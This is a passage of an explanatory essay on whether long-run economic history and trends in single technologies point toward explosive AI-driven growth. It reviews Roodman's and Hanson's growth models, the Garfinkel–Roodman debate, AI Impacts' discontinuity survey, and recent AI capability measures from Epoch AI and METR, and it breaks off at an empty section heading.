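| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1950–1980 | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| 1980–2010 | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

By 2019 the implied growth rate was about 7%, but actual growth that year was 2.9%. This explains why the median date is as early as 2047. Starting from 3% growth, a hyperbola with the same *B* would reach infinity around 2080.

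Roodman finds the same pattern by checking where each observation falls in the range that the model predicts from the previous one. If the model were right, these positions would be random. Instead they climb through 1820, 1870 and 1913 and fall steadily from 1960, and a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that they are independent. He also repeats the check using only the data available before each observation. Output in the first century of the industrial revolution was higher than this version predicts, and output since 1960 has been lower. We would expect long runs of misses in one direction if growth had changed in stages, as the economist Robin Hanson argues it did. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has debated this point with Roodman.

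Roodman doesn't rule out that the steady growth of the industrial era is a temporary, century-long departure from the curve, and the first millennium was a longer one. But in the formula, the growth rate depends on the level of output, not on the date. Output rose by only about half in the first millennium, whereas since 1960 it has risen almost ninefold, which should have more than tripled the growth rate. The growth rate fell instead, so the recent departure is much harder to dismiss as temporary.

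The model fits income per person worse than total output. Roodman's estimate of *B* for income per person is 1.70, and when he starts the model in 10,000 BCE, its median path explodes before 6000 BCE. Average income stayed almost flat for millennia and then rose quickly, and a model with one variable can't reproduce both. Total output looks smoother because population growth had already sped up before income took off.

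### Why Roodman doesn't forecast an explosion

Besides treating innovation as infinitely many tiny steps, Roodman's model holds investment rates fixed, whereas real people would change how much they save and invest. It also sets no limit on energy or natural resources. These last two omissions would matter if growth became extreme.

Roodman explores the second omission with a larger simulated economy, in which technology, capital, population and skills all depend on output. In one version, output explodes around the year 1800. He then lets natural resources renew slowly while economic activity uses them up. The explosion starts about a thousand years earlier, but as it approaches, resources collapse and output falls to zero. He picked the rates of renewal and damage for illustration, so the simulation shows that the same feedback can end in collapse but doesn't show how likely that is.

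Small early differences can matter just as much. In two runs without resource damage, Roodman started technology, capital and skills at 0.03117, which led the economy to explode, and at 0.03107, which led it to decay. Roodman suggests that the infinity is best read as a sign of this instability, so the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less may be too confident. He names AI as the most plausible cause of a large increase, and lists AI, pandemics and nuclear winter among the possible causes of a collapse.

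### How much of the ancient record is guesswork

Total output in Roodman's series is population multiplied by income per person. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE, population rises about 110-fold while income per person rises from $400 to $625, so a curve fitted to output in this period is mostly fitted to population.

For population between 10,000 BCE and 1400 CE, Roodman and Kremer both rely on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Such estimates draw on ancient censuses and on how many people a given type of farming could feed. Published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because the totals are often copied or adjusted from earlier ones. The climate researchers who built one widely used database put the uncertainty at 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

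There is even less evidence for population before 10,000 BCE. Kremer and Roodman take their three figures for this period from a 1960 magazine article by Edward Deevey. For 300,000 BCE, Deevey multiplied an inhabited area of 85 million square kilometres by 0.012 people per square kilometre to get a million people. Hanson (2000) objects that Deevey's estimates never went through peer review and cite no sources. Hanson preferred newer figures, but Roodman found that one of them, half a million people, seems to contain an arithmetic error, because its inputs give 9.65 million. Multiplying area by density also makes the estimated population grow whenever people settle new land, even if their technology stays the same.

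The income figures come mainly from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who estimated world output for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and later. Roodman assumes a subsistence income of $400 per person in 10,000 BCE and fills the gaps by letting income rise and fall with population. As a result, world income per person falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, when the Black Death reduced the population. Historians think the survivors became richer, at least in Europe.

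Brad De Long, an economist who built a series going back a million years, used a riskier method. He found that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, income per person was about $1,165 higher for each extra percentage point of population growth, and he used that relationship to estimate prehistoric incomes. Roodman doubts that a pattern from a period when incomes were rising above subsistence applies to one when they stayed at that level. Maddison later estimated that income per person fell slightly between the years 1 and 1000, whereas De Long's method implies that it rose by more than a fifth.

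De Long's figures don't produce stronger acceleration than Roodman's, although De Long's method could create acceleration on its own by turning any speed-up in population growth into higher income. With both series stopped in 2000, *B* is 0.52 for De Long's figures and 0.60 for Roodman's. The fit to De Long's figures puts the median explosion in 2022, which has already passed.

Errors in the ancient figures couldn't have produced the acceleration. At 1% growth a year, a single couple would have grown to today's population in about 2,200 years, and people have existed for far longer, so growth must have been much slower for most of history. Roodman also tested the effect of errors by dividing the oldest figures by about 2.7, and later ones by progressively less. This lowered *B* to 0.49, and multiplying instead raised it to 0.62.

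The evidence that the curve is smooth is much weaker. Roodman's test shifts all the old figures in the same direction, so it can't show what irregular errors would do. The first two estimates are 5,000 years apart, and growth could have jumped and fallen back several times between them without showing up in the data. The usual graph also hides departures from the curve. It plots output against the number of years before 2050, with both axes on logarithmic scales, so the 9,000 years up to 1050 CE take up as much space as the 900 years after it. On that graph, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like what Roodman calls "gentle undulations".

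### What a smooth curve would mean for AI

Suppose AI restored the feedback loop that falling birth rates broke, and output began to follow a hyperbola with *B* = 0.55 from today's growth of about 3% a year. Growth would reach 6% after 30 years, 12% after 45 and 24% after 53. The economy would follow the same curve throughout, but most of the change would come in the last two decades.

People might not recognise the acceleration early on. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an ideal observer would have to see to tell an accelerating pace from a constant one. If each improvement raised the pace by 10%, then by their formula the observer would need to see about 15 improvements for an error rate of 5%, even if they knew the starting pace and the size of the increase. By then the pace would have quadrupled.

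However, *B* could be different for AI research, because the historical value comes from a feedback loop that depended on births and farmland. People take about twenty years to reach adulthood, and new AI systems don't have that delay.

A return to Roodman's own curve would not look smooth either. At the 2019 level of output, growth would have to rise from about 3% a year to about 7%. That would put the economy back on its trend over the past 12,000 years, but anyone forecasting from the past forty years would see it as a sharp break.

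## Economic history: evidence that growth rose in separate steps

Two decades before Roodman fitted his curve, Robin Hanson proposed that growth rose in a few large steps, which would explain why the curve misses in long runs. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) describes two million years of world output as three periods of exponential growth, or growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. The growth rate is constant within each mode, so growth accelerates only in the transitions between modes.

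### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson started from De Long's output series but replaced Deevey's population figures with ten thousand people in 2 million BCE and half a million around 750,000 BCE. The resulting series had 54 data points.

In the May 2000 version, Hanson first fits the series with a sum of four exponentials. Each term grows at its own constant rate, and the largest term mainly determines how fast the total grows. The average error is 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favors the sum because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three, and Hanson does not correct for this difference.

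The four terms double every 230,000 years, 860 years, 58 years and 15 years. The first two seem to correspond to hunting and farming, and the last to industry. The 58-year term has no obvious historical counterpart. It seems to be needed only because a plain sum of exponentials switches from one mode to the next too sharply to match the slow start of industrial growth.

Hanson therefore tried a formula in which the sharpness of the switch is itself adjustable. If *x* is the old mode and *y* the new one, output is

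$$C = \left(x^{a} + y^{a}\right)^{1/a}$$

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, combination. With *a* = 1 it is the plain sum. The effect of *a* is easiest to see in the growth rate of the total, which is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates:

$$\text{growth rate of } C = \frac{x^{a}g_x + y^{a}g_y}{x^{a}+y^{a}}$$

Suppose the new mode is 1% as large as the old one. With *a* = 1, the new mode's growth rate gets a weight of about 1%. With *a* = 2.4, Hanson's estimate for farming, the weight is about 0.002%, so the new mode barely affects growth until it is nearly as large as the old one. With *a* = 0.094, his estimate for industry, the weight is 39%.

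Three modes combined in this way fit slightly better than the four-term sum, with the same number of parameters. Hanson adds the evolution of animal brains as an earlier mode, since the largest animal brain doubled in size roughly every 34 million years.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Growth while it dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | unknown | 16 doublings |
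| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150-fold | 8.9 doublings |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250-fold | 7.6 doublings |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145-fold | more than 9.2 doublings |

Hanson explains the two powers by how the modes interacted. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming replaced hunting abruptly. Industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied technology to farming. This is plausible, but economists normally use the CES formula with powers of one or less, so it is safer to read the 2.4 as a measure of how sharp the transition was than as a fact about how hunters and farmers interacted.

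Whether the transition to industry was smoother than the transition to farming also depends on how time is measured. By the formula, the growth rate took about 2,400 years to go from 10% to 90% of the way between the hunting rate and the farming rate. Going from 10% to 90% of the way between the farming rate and the industrial rate takes about 430 years, from roughly 1806 to 2234. The industrial transition is therefore faster in calendar time. It is smoother only relative to the new mode's own pace, since 430 years is 68 industrial doubling times, while 2,400 years is fewer than three farming doubling times.

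The six-year doubling time is the oddest entry in the table, because world output has never sustained growth that fast. Hanson argues that the economy is still in the middle of the transition. In his essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he says growth has so far reached about sixty times the farming rate, on its way to 150 times. The later figures count against this explanation. The formula weights the two modes equally in 2020, which implies growth of almost 6% a year, but output was growing at about 3% in 2019. The model therefore overshoots, for much the same reason as Roodman's hyperbola.

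### From three modes to a fourth

Hanson forecasts the next growth mode by assuming that its speed-up will resemble the earlier ones. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by each speed-up in the table gives new doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks.

The date of the next growth mode is much less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting only the growth of each mode's own term gives 2067 or 2075, and using brain evolution as the guide gives 2072 or 2120, depending on the method. Hanson also refitted the models to data that stopped in 1900. Industry's estimated doubling time hardly changed (6.4 years instead of 6.3), but the date when industry would dominate moved from 2020 to about 2060.

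He illustrates the change with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and the same power as the industrial transition. The new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041, so growth of 5% would become 5.3%. By 2047, if nothing slows it, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had from 2 million BCE until 2040.

The transition in Hanson's model fails Christiano's test, which requires output to double over some four-year period before the first one-year doubling begins. If growth starts at 6% a year, roughly what Hanson's fitted model implies for 2040, the growth-rate formula with his numbers gives a rise in output of about 55% in the four years before the one-year doubling. If growth starts at 3%, the rise is about 38%. In the year after the one-year doubling, output rises more than elevenfold. Hanson's own figures for 2040 and 2041 show growth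 building up even faster, which would make the failure clearer.

So even a transition as smooth as the industrial revolution would be abrupt by this test. In the model, a transition that smooth is spread over 68 of the new mode's doublings. That took more than four centuries when a doubling took six years, but it would take only three years if a doubling took 2.3 weeks.

The four-term sum fits the data almost as well as the CES version. It puts the doubling time of a fourth growth mode at 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, depending on which past speed-up repeats. In the last two cases, output never doubles in less than a year. Choosing between two curves that fit almost equally well can therefore change the forecast from weeks to years.

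### How much two or three transitions can tell you

Hanson calls his CES estimate "remarkably precise", and the three speed-ups are close together. But only two of them clearly compare one rate of output growth with another. The third compares the growth of human output with the growth of animal brains, which he concedes isn't obviously growth in output.

The precision of the forecast comes almost entirely from the third speed-up, the one based on brains. This can be checked with a standard prediction interval, assuming that the speed-ups, measured in doublings, follow a bell-shaped distribution. With all three values, the 95% range for the next speed-up runs from about 50-fold to 650-fold, which means a doubling time between half a week and seven weeks. With only the two values from economic history, the range runs from no speed-up to about 40,000-fold.

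Even this is generous, because the hunting rate rests on a couple of guesses about prehistoric population, and the industrial rate is a forecast of growth that hasn't happened. Using the 15-year doubling time of the late twentieth century instead reduces the last speed-up from about 145-fold to 60-fold.

There is also no mechanism that would make speed-ups repeat. Roodman points out that Hanson's equation, read literally, implies that the processes behind every later revolution were already running among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. Running the 15-year term backwards from 1903 to the year 1 gives an absurdly small amount, far less than a billionth of a second of one person's work. Hanson prefers the explanation that a new mode can't start until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. In that case, the exponentials only describe growth after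 each start, and the date of the next start depends on a threshold nobody has measured.

### The exchange between Garfinkel and Roodman

Growth could have risen in separate steps without following Hanson's pattern. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) argues that a one-off rise in growth in the modern era fits the evidence at least as well as long-run hyperbolic growth does. Garfinkel considered most of the premodern data extremely unreliable, and he traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He thought the better-grounded datasets were weak evidence against hyperbolic growth, but he mainly concluded that we know little about how premodern growth behaved.

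Garfinkel also fitted the formula that ties population growth to population, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding later estimates one at a time. His estimate of *B* didn't rise significantly above zero until he included data up to about 1750. Without the industrial revolution, the population record is consistent with constant exponential growth, but also with many other growth patterns. With data up to 1700, his range for *B* ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, just short of Roodman's preferred value for output.

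Roodman's main objection was that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong hypothesis. Garfinkel had defined hyperbolic growth as a growth rate proportional to output (*B* = 1). But any *B* above zero makes growth accelerate towards a singularity, so evidence against *B* = 1 does not settle the question in Garfinkel's title. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. He had started with *B* = 1 and had not fully rewritten the document around *B* > 0, partly because the archaeological data were too coarse to distinguish *B* = 0 from values well below 1.

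Roodman also complained that people in this debate kept claiming one curve fitted better than another without stating their assumptions about the errors. Without such assumptions, any curve fits, because any gap between it and the data can be counted as error. But he conceded that random shocks around his smooth curve couldn't fully explain the industrial revolution. His model, fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a 10% chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. He thought it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and even that all the episodes have already happened.

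Paul Christiano defended gradual acceleration with an extrapolation. Output grew perhaps fivefold between year 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the preceding ten thousand years, but Roodman's series rises less than 200-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE. Growth must therefore have sped up between the agricultural and industrial revolutions, not only during them. The argument is sensitive to the estimate for year 1, however. If output that year was twice as high as assumed, the extrapolation gives about 220-fold growth, much closer to Roodman's series.

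They also disagreed about what a long list of causes implies. Garfinkel listed many ways industrial economies differ from farming ones, including fossil fuels, faster transport, mass education, modern finance and organised research. Christiano answered that if many causes matter and each changes in its own time, their combined effect should change gradually, so a sudden break needs a reason for them all to change together. Garfinkel replied that they did change within the same few centuries, and that some caused others. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, for example, expanding trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and the machines then sustained growth.

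Radiocarbon dating offers some independent evidence, because the number of dated remains from a period is a rough guide to how many people were alive. Garfinkel had collected studies in which population surged at different times in different regions as intensive farming began, and Roodman called this his favourite part of the document. Separate regional surges would look like one smooth rise in a world total. Christiano wondered whether researchers had dated the start of "intensive" farming by the surge itself, which would make the match circular. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* reports that populations grew at about 0.04% a year during most of the last 12,000 years, and that societies taking up farming grew no faster than foragers living at the same time. That rate is over a hundred times Hanson's hunting rate, and foragers reached it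 too, so farming alone can't explain his first step. A constant rate over thousands of years also doesn't fit a hyperbola, in which the growth rate keeps rising.

Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data was useless for deciding the question. By the end, neither he nor Roodman defended a strong version of his original case. Garfinkel called the two stories comparably plausible, and Roodman pointed out that episodic growth doesn't rule out a singularity. If Hanson's pattern continued, a growth mode that doubled output every two weeks could give way within months to one that doubled it in hours.

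### How quickly the industrial revolution arrived

England has much better records than the world as a whole, and they go back far enough to show how its growth began. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated productivity there from 1250 to 1870 using wages and population. In their simplest version, the wage is

$$W = (1-\theta)\,A\left(\frac{Z}{L}\right)^{\theta}$$

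where *A* is productivity, *Z* is the fixed amount of land, *L* is the number of workers and θ is land's share in production. When a plague kills workers, the survivors have more land each and their wages rise, even though nobody has invented anything. If θ were a half, halving the workforce would raise wages by 41%. The Black Death gives an estimate of the real θ, and any wage change that population can't explain then counts as a change in productivity.

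England's population fell by half between 1300 and 1450 while wages rose. Population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. After that, wages were higher than the earlier relationship between wages and population would predict. The full model estimates productivity growth at zero until 1600, 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

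Both steps are small. The second, two centuries after the first, raised productivity growth from about 0.2% to 0.5% a year. Output growth rose more, but Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the difference to land becoming less important once steam engines replaced energy from fields and forests. When they hold land's importance fixed, they find a much larger break in productivity in 1810. Economists can therefore find a sharp or a modest technological break in the same wage and population records, depending on how they treat land.

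The estimates also changed between drafts. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's post *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) quoted an abstract that gave growth of 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810, followed by a "rapid acceleration". Bouscasse and colleagues' March 2023 draft gave 3% a decade until 1760 and 6% a decade from 1770. Growth still began in 1600 after each revision, but the size and date of the second step changed.

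English productivity had been growing for two hundred years by 1800, but wages stagnated through the eighteenth century because fast population growth absorbed the gains from better technology. Wages rose sharply after 1800, so dating the break by wages alone would put it much too late.

The estimate of zero growth before 1600 also doesn't quite refute Kremer. His theory requires only very slow progress in the late Middle Ages, and the rate his population figures imply for 1200 to 1500 is within the study's margin of error.

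### Growth by equal amounts, with rare breaks

Both Hanson and Roodman treat growth as a percentage of what already exists. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, question this for total factor productivity, or TFP, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. (Callum Jones is a different economist from Charles Jones, who proposed the research equation.) They compare two rules:

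$$\text{exponential: } A_{t+1} = (1+g)A_t \qquad\qquad \text{additive: } A_{t+1} = A_t + b$$

American total factor productivity (TFP) has risen by about 0.025 a year since 1947, on a scale where its 1947 level is 1. That was 2.5% growth at first, but it is only 1.25% once TFP has doubled. If TFP rises by a constant amount each year, the slowdown in percentage growth that has long puzzled economists needs no separate explanation.

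The economists tested the rules by using each one to forecast American TFP repeatedly, ten years ahead, with only the data available at the time. They allowed both *g* and *b* to drift. In 1890 they started with 90% of their confidence in the exponential rule. The evidence was inconclusive until the 1970s, but by 2022, when the data end, nearly all their confidence had moved to the additive rule, whose average squared error was less than half as large. Additive forecasts were also more accurate in 22 of 23 countries.

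In the growth formula, additive growth means *B* = −1 for TFP, so the growth rate halves when the level doubles. Growth can then accelerate only if the yearly increment *b* rises, and *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds only three such rises since 1550. The growth rates below are calculated from the paper's increments and levels.

| Period | Yearly gain, as a share of the 1930 level | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate at the end |
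|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1650 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1650–1830 | 0.105% | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.46% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Since 1930 | 4.18% | 4.2% | 0.9% |

Philippon links the last two breaks to waves of technology. He ties the 1930 break to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which were already decades old. Following other historians, he attributes the delay to the time it took to improve these inventions and put them to use on a large scale.

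The evidence for the 1930 break is good, because a formal test on American data alone finds a break in 1933. The evidence for the two earlier breaks rests on what Philippon calls "heroic assumptions". He had no TFP series for those centuries, so he inferred one from British income per person, assuming that working hours and capital's share of income stayed constant. Hours probably rose, which would make people look more productive than they were.

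The ninefold jump in 1930 is also partly an artefact, because Philippon's series switches from British to American data that year. In the American data, Callum Jones and colleagues find that the yearly gain in TFP rose by a factor of only about 3.5, from roughly 0.02 to 0.07 (with TFP set at 1 in 1890).

The statistical test compares only additive and exponential growth in productivity. It doesn't test hyperbolic growth or cover total output. Growing capital can make output per hour curve upwards even while TFP rises in a straight line. Under both models, forecasts made before the 1930s break were far too low, so predicting growth well between breaks gives no information about when the next break will come.

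### One record, several forecasts

Hanson's staircase and Roodman's curve are more similar than they look. In Hanson's table, output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting mode, and then the growth rate doubled 7.9 times. Dividing the second number by the first gives a *B* of 0.89, and the same calculation for farming gives 0.95. A hyperbola with a *B* of about 0.9 therefore passes through the staircase, and only a close look at the periods between the steps could distinguish the two. For hunting and most of farming, those periods have the worst data.

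The data since 1960, which are the best measured, favour growth in separate steps. A growth mode with a steady rate of 3% or 4% a year fits them much better than Roodman's curve does. However, Hanson's preferred version of the step model, in which growth is still rising towards a six-year doubling time, also fits them badly.

For AI, the two accounts differ mainly in how much warning the growth figures would give. If one feedback loop drives growth and AI restores it, the world's growth rate should climb for years before it becomes extreme, but if AI is a new mode, growth in total output may barely change until shortly before the shift. In that case, earlier warning would have to come from within the economy, and Hanson suggests looking for something small that already grows at the future rate. The number of scientific journals, for instance, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when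 world output took around a century to double. He noted in 2000 that computer hardware was doubling every one to two years. But most fast-growing sectors slow down as the size of the rest of the economy limits them, so this signal would produce many false alarms.

If growth rose in a one-off transition, as Garfinkel suggests, that gives no basis for predicting another, and the case for explosive growth would have to rest on theory and on what AI systems can do. *A note on historical economic growth*, from Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, says this would weaken the argument somewhat but not overturn it, since most growth models imply explosive growth once machines can do both research and production. It adds that either a smooth acceleration or a series of growth modes is enough to answer people who dismiss explosive growth on the grounds that growth has always been constant.

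Additive growth suggests a milder change. If AI brought a break as large as the earlier ones, the yearly gain in TFP would become 3.5 to 9 times as large, raising TFP growth from about 0.9% a year to between 3% and 8%. The growth rate would then start to fall. At the top of that range, productivity would double in about 13 years, by which time growth would be down to 4%.

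## Technology records: how often single technologies left their trend

World output reflects the contributions of thousands of technologies, so one of them could suddenly improve a hundredfold without changing the total much. AI Impacts searched the records of individual technologies for such jumps, partly to find out how surprising one would be in AI.

### Ten large breaks in 38 trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed abruptly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. They then looked for measures with usable records, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day.

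Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity worth ten years of earlier progress, and 15 had one worth at least a hundred. But many of these trends were so erratic that a surprising point meant little. Only ten events produced a hundred-year break from a clear earlier trend:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | height of structures | over 1,000 |
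| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
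| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of crossing | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | highest working temperature | 140 |

These ten events affected 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. The share for technologies in general should be lower, because the researchers searched for jumps, and AI Impacts describes the sample as heavily skewed towards large ones. The researchers excluded quantities that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. Some records are short, so the researchers may have missed a few jumps.

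On average, a trend had about one large, clear break per thousand years, which is about a 1% chance per decade. That is probably too low for a modern technology, since several records go back thousands of years and most of the discontinuities came after 1800. Grace (2020), an update by one of the project's main authors, points out that better recent data might explain some of the increase after 1800.

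Large, clear breaks also accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend. If the number of breaks depends on how much progress occurs rather than how much time passes, a fast-moving field should have more breaks per decade.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the default chance of a large discontinuity "quite low" and finds the arguments that AI is different uncompelling, though not decisively so. AI Impacts had verified only about five discontinuities when it wrote this. After the fuller search, Grace thought they were more common than she had believed, though still not very common.

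### What nuclear weapons changed

In about a thousand years, chemical explosives doubled in power twice, from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which added another eleven doublings at once. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this gain would have taken about 7,000 years at the old pace, and over 3,000 years with other reasonable choices of trend.

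The cost of an explosion changed much less than power per weight, which jumped 2,000-fold. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates that an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including development, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton. These numbers are rough, partly because the $16,800 comes from an anecdote in which a pilot told an admiral before take-off that the bomb had cost about $25 million. The TNT price also leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, so the atomic bomb may have compared better than these figures suggest.

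AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress tends to be smoother in whatever people care about most, because they search hard for improvements there and usually find plenty of small ones. The wider survey gives this some support. The 16 trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. Six trends that measured how well a product did its job had two discontinuities in total, neither large.

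A determined builder can push one feature to an extreme without making anything very useful. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it apparently never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years.

People who expect abrupt progress in AI sometimes compare it to a nuclear chain reaction. Grace points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) that this analogy is about how quickly a pile of fissile material goes from inert to highly reactive as someone adds more of it. The leap in bomb power, by contrast, came mainly from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. You could therefore accept that AI has a similar tipping point without expecting a 7,000-year jump, or the reverse.

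### Smooth progress that crosses a threshold

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the record ocean liner, but aeroplanes had gained that speed gradually. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, which liners didn't average until 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. Aeroplanes improved in speed and range over the next 16 years, but the transatlantic record didn't reflect any of the gains in speed until an aeroplane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping, and then it reflected them all at once.

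The intercontinental missile is an even clearer case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it has to travel at about 7,000 knots. The first one to do so was therefore bound to break the transatlantic speed record by a huge margin, however gradually rockets had improved. Grace argues that anyone following rocket speeds, rather than only the transatlantic record, could have predicted the jump.

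This resembles the switch from farming to manufacturing in growth theory, where a slowly improving method has no effect until it becomes the better choice. AI could replace a kind of worker in the same way if its reliability improved steadily but employers could use it only once it reached some minimum reliability.

The size of a jump depends on what you measure. The telegraph's 2,085-year jump applies to a 140-character message. The first cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in the total capacity of transatlantic cables between 1956 and 2018.

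### Breaks that started a faster trend

Many of the jumps in level came with a jump in the growth rate. By Grace's quick count, progress changed pace fairly sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the power of nuclear weapons rose another thousandfold between 1945 and 1960. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace infers that a discontinuity makes further fast progress more likely, but says the pattern needs checking before anyone relies on it.

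The land speed record began rising much faster without registering as a discontinuity. When jet-propelled cars arrived, its growth increased from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour per year. The new records came so close together that no single one was ten years ahead of the long-run linear trend.

Ship size shows the opposite problem. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven discontinuities of at least ten years when the researchers assumed linear or exponential growth, and none when they fitted a hyperbola. If all ships followed that hyperbola, the *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years ahead of the trend instead of 400. But the hyperbola reached infinity in the late 1860s, and Grace's impression is that ship size changed little after that. On many measures, nobody built a bigger ship than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

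### AI since 2023

AI Impacts examined two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and errors in an image-recognition contest from 2010 to 2012. In neither did it find a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The image-recognition result is weak evidence because the trend before AlexNet, the breakthrough program of 2012, rests on only two years of results.

A bigger problem is that, with a ten-year threshold, finding no substantial discontinuity in AI does little to rule out a jump that people would find enormous. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and before April 2024 the best score rose by about 8 points a year. Globaia, a website that charts data on AI, shows the best score rising from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Even if that entire rise had happened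 overnight, it would have equalled only six and a half years of progress at the earlier pace, too little for AI Impacts' method to count it as a substantial discontinuity.

The index does show a change of slope. After April 2024 the best score rose by about 15 points a year, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration. This roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a later analysis, Epoch AI finds steady progress of 14 points a year since the first of these models appeared in September 2024, against 6 for models without this ability. AI's faster pace may have come from a new kind of system with a steeper trend of its own, like the jet cars. But Epoch AI's breakpoint is five months before the first reasoning model, so either the date is imprecise or something else contributed.

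Epoch AI also tested which curve best predicted results it had left out of the fit. For three of four measures of AI capability, two separate straight lines did better than the alternatives, which included a single straight line and a hyperbola. This favours a step up to a faster pace over an acceleration that keeps building. But with only a few years of data, a gradual change can look much like a sudden one, and Epoch AI says that real accelerations might be more continuous than the single breakpoint assumed in its paper on the index.

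The evaluation organisation METR instead measures how long a skilled person takes on tasks that an AI system completes 50% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, although a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. Globaia's chart of METR's data reaches about 17 hours in April 2026, with a doubling time of 129 days since 2023. According to Epoch, growth in this measure sped up by 40% in October 2024.

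A ten-year discontinuity at that pace would be 28 doublings at once, which would take the horizon from 16 hours to tasks that would take a person more than half a million years. Much smaller jumps could go unnoticed now, because METR's longest tasks take about 16 hours and METR considers measurements above that unreliable. A model that can do nearly all of these tasks might have a horizon of 20 hours or 200.

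Newer evidence points to a second change of slope. In a report of 5 November 2026, which Globaia summarises, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the index had risen by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 a year since then, or 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR adds models from other companies, the figure falls to 1.4. METR thinks this lower figure is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, but too low if the competitors' earlier models were better tuned to these tests. The results fit a one-off rise in pace about as well as a loop in which each gain speeds up the next.

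A jump in level is harder to establish. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026, so a score of 174 in November would mean half a year's progress in about two months. But Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models, and this can shift earlier scores by a few points.

### Why one test can leap

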